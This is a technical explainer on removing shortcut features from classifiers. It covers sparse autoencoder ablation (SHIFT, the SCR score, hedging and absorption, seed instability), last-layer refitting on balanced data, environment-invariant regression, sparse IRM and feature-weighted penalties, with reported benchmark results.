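When a deep feature mixes beaks and water, a coefficient on that feature can't separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this by converting the deep features into new ones, called latents, before any are selected. Ideally each latent represents one concept, so a person can switch off water without affecting the rest.

### Sparsity on activations instead of weights

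Let x be the activations at some layer for one input, for instance the deep features of a photograph. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form of an SAE as

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E),
x̂ = W_D·h + b_D,
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |h_j|.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. h_j is the activation of latent j, and column d_j of W_D is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction x̂. There are usually far more latents than coordinates in x, but the penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one input.

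The penalty has the same form as the lasso's but applies to activations rather than coefficients. The lasso has one coefficient per feature for the whole dataset, so a zero removes the feature everywhere. An SAE has one activation per latent for each input, so a latent for bamboo can be zero on most photographs and active on the few that show bamboo. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior belief that few concepts are present in any one image, rather than that few concepts matter for the label. The loss doesn't use the labels, so training doesn't favour shortcuts for predicting well, but it doesn't identify them either, and someone has to do that afterwards.

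Rescaling can also defeat the L1 penalty, much as rescaling between layers can defeat a penalty on input weights. Halving every activation and doubling every column of W_D halves the penalty without changing x̂. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe two standard remedies in *Aligned Training*: fixing the length of each column at one, or multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

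If x feeds a linear last layer with coefficient vector b_k for class k, the class score splits into contributions from the latents:

score_k(x) = constant + Σ_j h_j(x)·(b_k·d_j) + b_k·(x − x̂).

Setting latent j to zero changes the score by exactly −h_j(x)·(b_k·d_j). The last term in the score comes from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If a developer keeps this term, any shortcut information in it survives the ablation, but discarding it may also remove useful information.

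### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use latents to remove shortcuts from text classifiers. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on its training data, and keep the latents with large effects.
2. Have a person look at text that activates each of these latents and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task.
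3. Set the marked latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data, with those latents still at zero.

The effect in step 1 is the change in the loss when latent j is set to zero. Measuring it separately for thousands of latents would be slow, so Marks and colleagues approximate it by −h_j·(∂loss/∂h_j). A single backward pass gives this value for every latent. A more accurate version averages the gradient at ten points between zero and the latent's actual value.

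Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, using two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They inspected the latents and judged 55 of 67 irrelevant for Pythia and 43 of 46 irrelevant for Gemma.

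| Classifier | Pythia, average | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, average | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
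| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

SHIFT reduced how often the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relation. Retraining on the biased data didn't bring the dependence back. For Gemma, the ablation alone did much worse than a concept bottleneck, and most of the improvement came with retraining.

The neuron results are the best argument here for using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they gave up on having people judge them. They then chose neurons using the balanced labels, which SHIFT didn't have, and still got worse results than SHIFT. The neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for recognising the profession.

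However, Bias in Bios may be too easy to show that an SAE is needed, because biographies reveal gender through single words such as "she" and "Mr". In one replication with Pythia, ablating only ten latents from the SAE at the embedding layer, where the network has not yet combined words, gave 85.6% average and 72.3% worst-group accuracy. Ablating only the latents from later layers gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, with no SAE, gave 93.7% and 89.2% for a classifier on an early layer, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. For a classifier on the layer that SHIFT had used, the same deletion gave an average accuracy of only 86.5%.

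The critics who ran this replication blame the dataset rather than the method, and point to later work on harder data. SHIFT could still have an advantage when the shortcut is unknown, because it only requires someone to recognise an irrelevant latent when they see it, whereas deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the shortcut. But Marks and colleagues built the gender bias into the data and then judged the latents themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that a person would notice a shortcut they weren't expecting.

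### The spurious correlation removal score

SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes an automated version of this experiment. It trains a deliberately biased linear classifier, sets to zero the k latents most associated with the shortcut, and measures accuracy on the intended label. The *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

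SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased),

where A is accuracy on balanced data and A_unbiased belongs to a classifier trained without the bias. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

A high score with small k requires a few latents to capture the whole shortcut and little else. Karvonen and colleagues vary k from 5 to 500 and focus on 20, few enough for a person to inspect. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced the score, using a language model instead of a human to judge latents. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, so the faster version without it is a reasonable substitute. But that version uses labels for the shortcut to choose the latents, so SCR measures how well a dictionary isolates a known shortcut, not how easily someone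 could discover an unknown one.

The score may be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four SAEs and computed SCR repeatedly during training. With k = 500 latents ablated, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With k = 10, it fell for two of the four. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that recovered those features better tended to have lower SCR scores at large k. The score also varied when the test was rerun on one fixed SAE with a different random seed. At k = 10, this variation makes a difference of less than about 0.03 between two single runs uninformative, and the average score was only 0.17.

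The 2024 paper found that scores rose during training on average, so the problem may depend on the SAE and the settings. Chanin advises against using SCR to evaluate SAEs at all. This weakens the SAEBench finding that Matryoshka SAEs do best at removing spurious correlations. These SAEs contain nested dictionaries, and the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the activations on their own. Matryoshka SAEs also scored best on several other tests.

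### Muting latents with a few labelled images

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the idea to image classifiers and replace the human judge with a small set of labels. They train an SAE with an L1 penalty on the deep features. For each latent, they compute the correlation between its activation and a binary label for whether the image contains the shortcut. They then zero the 1% of latents with the highest correlations and pass the reconstruction to the classifier's unchanged last layer.

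The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images from each of the four groups. "Last layer retrained" refers to deep feature reweighting. AlexNet is an older and simpler image network than ResNet-50.

| Data and network | Original | Last layer retrained | Latents muted | Latents muted, labels from one class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
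| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 45.6% |

Muting did better in three of the four cases. Its main advantage seems to be that it needs few labels. Retraining has to estimate thousands of coefficients from 100 images, while muting needs only one correlation per latent. With 200 labelled images per group, retraining ResNet-50 reached 73.0% on skin lesions and 83.4% on Waterbirds, almost the same as muting. For AlexNet, retraining was ahead on both datasets. Each test group had only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about four points at 75% accuracy, so the smaller differences could be noise.

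The last column is especially useful for medical data, where one of the four groups may be missing. Ahsan and colleagues could find the latents for the coloured patches using benign lesions alone. The label doesn't vary within one class, so a latent can't correlate with the patches just because it correlates with the label. Making the groups equal in size has a similar effect. In the original Waterbirds training set, bird type and background are so closely correlated that the method could mute a latent for waterbirds by mistake.

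Ahsan and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed roughly level until they had muted more than 70% of the latents, and they take this as a sign that shortcut and core latents are well separated. This result also implies that most latents have little effect on the classifier, so good accuracy after muting 1% doesn't show that the method chose exactly the right ones.

Correlation with a shortcut shows that a latent responds to it, while SHIFT ranks latents by their effect on the classifier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines a similar difference in language models, between a latent's association with the output and the effect of ablating it. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent with the strongest association hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked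 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four models, a gradient calculation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of ablations that had an effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit to the same activations.

For an SAE on the deep features, a developer can use both rankings. The correlation identifies latents that respond to the shortcut, and the product h_j·(b_k·d_j) gives each latent's exact contribution to the score. A latent that is high on both is a good candidate for ablation.

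### When a latent merges bird and water

These methods work best if each latent represents one concept. The training loss doesn't guarantee this, and an example with the Waterbirds proportions shows why. Suppose the network represents "waterbird" by a direction u and "water" by a perpendicular direction v, both of length one. A waterbird on water then has activations u + v, a waterbird on land has u, a landbird on water has v, and a landbird on land has 0.

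If the dictionary has room for only one latent, its direction can be any mixture of u and v. The best activation for an input x is the inner product of x with that direction. Leaving out the biases and the penalty, the average reconstruction errors are:

- 0.258 for a latent that represents only the bird;
- 0.232 for a latent that represents only the water;
- 0.025 for the best mixture, 0.69u + 0.73v.

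The mixture has about a tenth of the error because bird and water usually appear together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this merging *hedging* in *Feature Hedging*. For a waterbird on land, ablating the mixed latent would subtract 0.47u + 0.50v, removing nearly half of the bird signal and leaving a negative amount of water.

With a second latent, the autoencoder can represent both concepts, but the L1 penalty can favor a latent that combines them. With separate latents for bird and water, a waterbird on water has a total activation of 2. One latent in the combined direction (u + v)/√2 can represent it with an activation of 1.41. A similar reduction in the L1 penalty led the lasso to select a single summary feature over the two core features behind it. For λ above about 0.05, the following pair of latents has a lower loss than separate ones. The last two columns show how much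 of v remains in the reconstruction, ignoring a small amount of shrinkage.

| Group | Share of images | Combined latent | Water latent | Water signal | Water signal with the water latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

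The water latent doesn't activate on 85% of the images with water, because the combined latent activates instead whenever there is also a waterbird. Someone inspecting the water latent would probably still be satisfied with it, since its direction is exactly v and every image that activates it shows water. Ablating it would improve results for landbirds on water, one of the rare groups, but would leave the whole water signal in place for waterbirds on water.

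Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pattern in real language models and named it *absorption*. One SAE had a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S, but it didn't respond to the word "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter, and ablation confirmed that the model was using the information from that latent. The same problem appeared in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In their example, merging the features doesn't increase reconstruction error, because "short" always starts with S. In the Waterbirds version it increases the error slightly, because some waterbirds are on land.

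The outcome depends on how strongly the concepts are correlated. *Feature Hedging* reports that, when two features were only weakly correlated, an SAE with a latent for each one learned them correctly. A shortcut, however, is usually strongly correlated with the core feature. Changing the dictionary size doesn't fully solve the problem, because hedging gets worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption gets worse in wide ones. Some hedging remained even with 65,536 latents.

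### Different seeds give different latents

The latents an SAE learns can depend on the random initialisation of its weights, much as the lasso's choice between duplicate features could depend on the order of the columns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M.

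Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, so one SAE may have a clear latent for a shortcut that another lacks. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the SAE loss, which, unlike the lasso's, isn't convex and has many local minima.

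In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the latents that don't recur across runs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations and called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In SAEs that kept only the 64 largest activations, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The individual unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same space.

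Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation where 20 of 100 true features lay in a two-dimensional plane within a 32-dimensional space. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 features almost every time. Inside the plane, they learned different sets of directions, and a given latent reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of a few directions can describe points in a plane, and the data didn't favour one set strongly enough for every run to learn it.

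Deleting the whole subspace instead of a single latent could work for a shortcut that occupies a small plane of its own. But the unstable latents in GPT-2 together spanned an effective 59–65% of all the available dimensions, far too many to delete. A developer would still have to find the part that belongs to the shortcut.

Unstable latents had little effect on GPT-2's predictions as a group, which is reassuring for most uses of SAEs but less so for finding shortcuts. These latents were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation and word fragments, which are plausible shortcuts in text. A convincing description doesn't make a latent more reliable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions could still score highly, although few of the latents were stable.

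### Does an ablation carry over to another dictionary?

Similar directions don't guarantee similar ablations, because two latents can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the ablations themselves, in two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each sampled latent, Li found its best match in an SAE with another seed, ablated each of them separately, and recorded the change in the network's output. A pair passed if

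(sum of squared differences between the two changes) / (sum of squares of the original change) ≤ 0.25.

In the three main settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed, while no randomly permuted matches did. The 12% came from a middle layer of DINOv2, where even pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed in 208 of 512 cases. Most pairs passed at the second-to-last layer, with half as many latents.

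Li also tried replacing a latent with several latents from the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all of them. If the other SAE had merely divided the same information differently, this should have fixed many of the poor matches. It fixed at most 11 out of 544 to 2,048 in any setting. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared subspace is enough, because a subspace describes the directions that latents add, while the effect of an ablation also depends on which inputs activate them. But the two studies used different kinds of networks and SAEs, so they don't directly contradict each other.

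There is a quick way to predict which ablations will carry over. At the layer where the latents sit, the relative error between their contributions is

1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two latents are equally strong, with c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9. They would look like a good match, but the error is 0.29, just over the limit. In the main comparison, this rule predicted the wrong result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

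Ablating "the" shortcut latent therefore removes one dictionary's version of part of the shortcut. Another dictionary may split that part among several latents or merge it with the core feature, so the list of latents to remove won't transfer. The selection procedure may transfer better. Ahsan and colleagues trained a new SAE and reselected the latents for each of three seeds. On skin lesions with ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across seeds, although the dictionaries were probably quite different.

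It makes sense to repeat the search in several SAEs, ablate a group of latents in each, and compare the effects on every combination of label and shortcut. If only some combinations improve, absorption is a likely reason. If all the SAEs give similar results, the finding doesn't depend on one seed, although the network may still have backup features for the same cue.

### Changes to SAE training

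The choice of sparsity rule strongly affects how many latents are unstable. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty had 0.3% unstable latents, compared with 10% at a similar level of sparsity for the rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The L1 SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% instead of 89%, so they could miss a rare shortcut. Longer training helped up to a point, but about 8% of latents were still unstable under the fixed-number rule after 10 billion tokens.

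Gerasimov and colleagues got a better compromise by pooling the latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary consisted mostly of stable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This method is stability selection applied to a dictionary, and it has a similar weakness, since it could leave out a shortcut that each SAE represents differently.

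Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training takes less compute because it needs only one SAE. It forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one. In small ReLU dictionaries, the share of latents that never activate fell from about 20% to almost zero, and directions became more similar across seeds. SCR scores improved at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B they improved only when more than about 110 latents were active per input. Given Chanin's audit, those scores are weak evidence that the method isolates shortcuts better.

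Brzozowski and Chung also report that archetypal SAEs, an earlier proposal for stable dictionaries, appeared stable because every run started from the same point. A test of stability therefore has to vary the starting point as well as the seed.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their small inner dictionaries must represent general concepts such as "water" without help from more specific latents. But hedging is worst in small dictionaries. *Feature Hedging* proposes adjusting the weight of each inner dictionary in the loss, which improves the balance between the two problems but eliminates neither. When a shortcut accompanies the core feature in 95% of images, changing the training images may help more than changing the SAE, because both problems arise from the correlation.

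## Adding the information that sparsity lacks

When a core feature and a shortcut are identical in the training data, no penalty that treats them alike can favour the core feature. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader result about data from a single source. For any linear predictor that uses a variable outside the core set, there is a distribution in which the core variables relate to the label exactly as they should but that predictor is still the best one available, so more data from the same source can't rule it out.

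To get a sparse fit that drops the shortcut, a developer has to add information or an assumption. The information can be images in which the shortcut is uninformative, data from several sources, or knowledge about what causes the label. Methods that only reweight the existing data add an assumption instead.

### Refitting on balanced data

Deep feature reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, works as follows:

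1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep the whole smallest group and an equal number of random images from each other group.
4. Standardise the deep features and fit a new last layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, choosing λ for the best worst-group accuracy on images kept aside for the purpose.
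5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the coefficients.

In balanced data the background matches the label half the time, so it correlates with neither the label nor the bird. In the earlier two-feature example, its covariance with the residual would then be zero for any coefficient on the core feature. The L1 fit would therefore drop it at every λ above zero, no matter how well the background predicted the label in training.

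The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its shortcut is the mention of an identity group. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
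|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, as we should expect when a classifier stops using a feature that predicts the label in most of the data.

### How much of this is due to the L1 penalty?

Most of the improvement came from refitting on balanced data, not from the L1 penalty. Without the penalty, Kirichenko and colleagues got 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, which accounts for about 13 of the 18 points gained on Waterbirds and 39 of the 41 on CelebA. The remaining points probably have more to do with sample size than with shortcuts. The balanced Waterbirds set has around 500 images for 2,048 deep features, and a fit with four times as many coefficients as examples needs some kind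 of penalty. When the same researchers refitted a last layer on 45,000 or more images, they used an L2 penalty and saw no need for L1.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, replaced the tuned L1 penalty with a fixed L2 penalty and reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA. They saw similar performance with L1. This isn't a clean test of sparsity, because they trained the layer by gradient steps on small batches, and they suspect that L1 doesn't produce zeros under that kind of training. Each step on the L1 penalty moves a small positive coefficient down by a fixed amount, so it overshoots zero and comes back from the other side. The coefficient stops at zero only if the solver includes a soft-thresholding step. Adding λ Σ|b_j| to the loss in a standard training script therefore gives many small coefficients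 and hardly any zeros.

Averaging has a similar effect on the original method. A feature that only one of the ten fits selects still has a non-zero coefficient in the average. To get a short list to inspect, it is better to count how many of the ten fits select each feature.

Sparsity may be more useful for choosing among features from the whole network. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) collects the features from every layer and fits a linear classifier to them on balanced data with a group lasso, which penalises all the coefficients of one feature together. It then keeps a top percentage of the features, ranked by coefficient size, and fits a new classifier to them. Compared with refitting the last layer alone, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion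 photographs, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is about as large as the variation between random seeds, so only the CelebA result is much evidence for the method.

In that experiment, the same sparse procedure chose different features depending on the balance of the data. When Hameed and colleagues ran it on unbalanced data, it picked more features from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

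### Where balanced data fall short

Refitting the last layer works well only if the extractor has learned the core feature. Without pretraining on ImageNet, the Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting raised it only to 53.9%, presumably because 4,795 images are too few to learn about birds from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, refitting reached 85.0% without pretraining. Refitting is also less effective when the shortcut predicts the class perfectly in training. In a version of Colored-MNIST with five classes, Kirichenko and colleagues got 93.8% after refitting when the colour matched the class in 80% of training images, but 77.3% when it always matched.

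Some dependences are hard to undo by refitting only the last layer. When texture and shape conflict, ImageNet classifiers tend to follow texture, choosing the shape in only 21.4% of cases. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

The balanced images should also be new to the network. Refitting on a balanced part of the training set gave only 80.7% on CelebA. When the researchers removed the blond men, the rarest group, from the extractor's training data and used them only for the refit, the result rose to 89.0%. An extractor that has fitted the rare images gives them deep features that differ from those of new images in the same group, so the last layer learns from a misleading sample.

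Group labels are also expensive to collect. LaBonte and colleagues tested how well a classifier can do without them by refitting its last layer on held-out data in which only the classes were balanced.

| Held-out data for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| As it comes | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% |

Balancing the classes appears to be enough on Waterbirds, but only because the validation images, like the test images, already have equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class. CelebA's validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set, and there group labels added another 13 points.

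Exact balance isn't necessary. When LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of worst-group images, the first quarter of them produced 67% of the total improvement on average over four datasets, although some of that came from balancing the classes. They also found useful images without group labels by requesting labels for the images on which the final network and an earlier snapshot of it disagreed most. This method gave 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, but it still used a small set of group labels to choose the settings.

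Very small label budgets are risky, as Ahsan and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier showed when refitting with 25 images per group made it worse.

The most serious limitation is that balancing works only for shortcuts that someone has labelled. A set balanced for background can still be unbalanced for the camera, the season or the photographer, and an L1 fit on that set is likely to keep a feature that tracks one of those.

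### Comparing environments

A developer who can't label the shortcut may still have data from several environments, such as different hospitals. If a feature's link to the label changes from one hospital to another, it is a poor candidate for a core feature. Fan and colleagues turn this idea into an objective for linear regression. Write r = y − Σ_j b_j·x_j for the residual and E_e for the average in environment e. The fit minimises

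Σ_e E_e[r²] + γ · Σ_{j: b_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E_e[x_j·r])².

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second applies only to variables the model uses, and it is zero when each of them is uncorrelated with the residual in each environment. Ordinary least squares guarantees this only for the pooled data, where a positive correlation in one environment can cancel a negative one in another. The squared error is still necessary because the second term is also zero for a model that uses no variables.

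Their two-variable example has a core variable x₁ that causes the label and a shortcut x₂ that the label causes:

x₁ = √0.5·ε₁,
y = x₁ + √0.5·ε₀,
x₂ = s·y + ε₂,

where the ε's are independent standard normal noise and s differs between environments. The best coefficients within each environment are as follows.

| Variables in the model | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
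| x₂ only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.89 and 0.22 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

Suppose the developer has data with s = 0.5 and s = 1. Least squares on the pooled data gives coefficients of 0.79 and 0.28, so it uses the shortcut. Only the model that uses x₁ alone has the same best coefficient in both environments, and it has the lowest objective once γ exceeds about 32.

The method fails if the two environments have the same s, because then they are effectively one environment. Two hospitals that use the same metal token give no information about the token. The method also fails when the two values of s multiply to 1. With s = 0.5 and s = 2, the best coefficient for x₂ alone is 0.40 in both environments, so the shortcut looks as stable as the core variable. The total squared error is also the same for both variables, since using x₂ alone gives errors of 0.8 and 0.2, and using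 x₁ alone gives 0.5 and 0.5. A third environment with a different s would distinguish the shortcut from the core variable.

More generally, Fan and colleagues show that the method identifies the core variables if every set that contains a shortcut has different best coefficients in at least two environments, where a shortcut is a variable that correlates, in the pooled data, with whatever the core variables leave unexplained. Two environments can be enough, but they have to differ noticeably, because similar environments require a larger γ, and a larger γ requires more data. In the example, the required γ grows roughly with the square of (s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ − s₂), so it would be about 40 times larger with values of 1 and 0.9 than with 1 and 0.5.

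The invariance term removes shortcuts but does not penalize harmless variables that are unrelated to the label. Fan and colleagues add a sparsity penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients to drop those variables.

This method is hard to use on a last layer because its second term depends on which coefficients are zero. An exact solution therefore requires searching over subsets of features, and 30 features already have about a billion subsets. The researchers tried a smooth approximation with 70 variables, far fewer than the 2,048 features in the last layer. A developer could first reduce the number of features with an L1 fit, but this step may drop the core feature, as it did with the 95% shortcut. The method also assumes that the core variables have the same relationship with the label everywhere. If one hospital diagnoses pneumonia by stricter criteria than another, the core features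 will look unstable too.

### Sparse invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies a similar idea to whole networks. It trains the network on all environments together and penalises the slope of each environment's loss with respect to the last layer. If the slope is zero in every environment, the shared last layer is the best one for each.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that a large network can make this penalty zero by memorising the training data. A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss in every environment, and therefore zero slope, whichever features it uses. They prove that if the shortcut and noise features alone outnumber the training examples, a linear model that uses no core features can minimise the training objective.

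Their remedy is to limit the number of weights. Each weight gets a mask of 0 or 1, at most K masks can be 1, and training adjusts the masks and weights together. The table shows test accuracy for a network with 640 units per layer on Colored-MNIST and for ResNet-18 on two image datasets. The test data reverses the link between shortcut and label.

| Method | Colored-MNIST | Colored Object | CIFAR-MNIST |
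|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.6% | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| Sparsity only | 23.5% | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| IRM only | 60.2% | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| IRM, then pruning | 69.3% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Sparse IRM | 73.6% | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary training without the shortcut | 74.5% | 87.9% | 83.7% |

The second row is the most direct evidence on this question. Sparsity alone added one to three points, and the Colored-MNIST network still relied on colour. When the objective also compared environments, the same sparsity added 13 to 15 points. Pruning after training did worse than pruning during it, and on Colored Object it did worse than no pruning, probably because the dense network had already learned the wrong features.

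Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to read the colour from the learned features. It was correct 89% of the time on features learned with IRM and 50% on those learned with Sparse IRM, which is no better than guessing between two colours. Few methods remove a shortcut this thoroughly, since most leave it in the features and only change the weights on it.

They attribute the benefit to a small subnetwork having no room for all the spurious and random features. This explains why sparsity limits memorisation, which takes many weights, but a single strong shortcut such as colour fits easily into a small network, and only the comparison between environments discourages the network from using it. Their guarantee for the linear case sets K to the number of core features, which a developer won't know, although the experiments weren't sensitive to K. The environments were also artificial,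 with two known strengths of correlation. On CIFAR-MNIST, the method still scored 20 points below a network trained without the shortcut.

### Penalising features unequally

The penalty can also include knowledge about the features. Hong and colleagues compared several such penalties. The rows below use the pair with a 90% core feature and a 95% shortcut to show the effects of correct and incorrect knowledge, all with λ = 0.4. The classifier follows whichever feature has the larger coefficient.

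| Penalty | Knowledge supplied | Core | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on both | None | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| L1, with known features exempt | Core feature listed as known | 0.80 | 0 |
| L1, with known features exempt | Shortcut listed by mistake | 0 | 0.90 |
| EYE | Core feature listed as known | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| EYE | Shortcut listed by mistake | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Causal effect | Effects of 1 (core) and 0.001 (shortcut) | 0.57 | 0.00 |
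| Causal effect | Effects estimated from the training data | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With each of these penalties, a correct list changes which feature the classifier follows. Exempting the core feature from the L1 penalty is the simplest option and gives the cleanest result here, because the shortcut drops out at λ = 0.32 and the core feature keeps its full coefficient. EYE is less decisive. Its penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 1 on the listed feature alone and 2 on the unlisted feature alone. But when the unlisted coefficient is close to zero, a small increase in either coefficient raises the penalty by the same amount. A shortcut that predicts this well therefore keeps some weight at every λ that keeps the core feature.

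If the list exempts the shortcut from the penalty by mistake, the L1 fit drops the core feature at λ = 0.15 instead of 0.54, and raising λ further has no effect on the shortcut. This mistake is most likely when somebody builds the list from the training data, for example by listing the features that correlate strongly with the label.

Estimated causal effects have the same weakness. A natural way to estimate the effect of the background is to compare images that have the same value of the core feature, which here means a regression on both features. This regression gives the unpenalised coefficients from before, 0.32 for the core feature and 0.67 for the shortcut. Because the penalty is inversely proportional to the estimated effect, it is less than half as strong on the shortcut as on the core feature. Even if the core feature were right 99% of the time, the estimated effect of the background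 would be 0.16, although its true effect is zero.

An experiment gives a better estimate of the shortcut's effect. If we paste the same bird onto a different background and ask a person what it is, the label won't change. The estimate doesn't need to be precise, but it has to use information from outside the training labels. If the core feature's effect is 1 and λ = 0.4, any estimate below about 0.6 for the shortcut leaves the core feature with the larger coefficient.

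If the list is incomplete, core features missing from it are treated like shortcuts, as in Hong and colleagues' MultiNLI experiment.

### Decorrelating features by reweighting

The last approach needs no group labels, environments or expert list. It gives each training example a weight, chosen so that the features are uncorrelated in the weighted data. One version minimises

Σ_{i≠j} Cov_w(x_i, x_j)²,

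where Cov_w is the covariance in the weighted data, and then fits a weighted regression. With unlimited data and complete independence among the features, theory guarantees coefficients of zero for the unstable ones.

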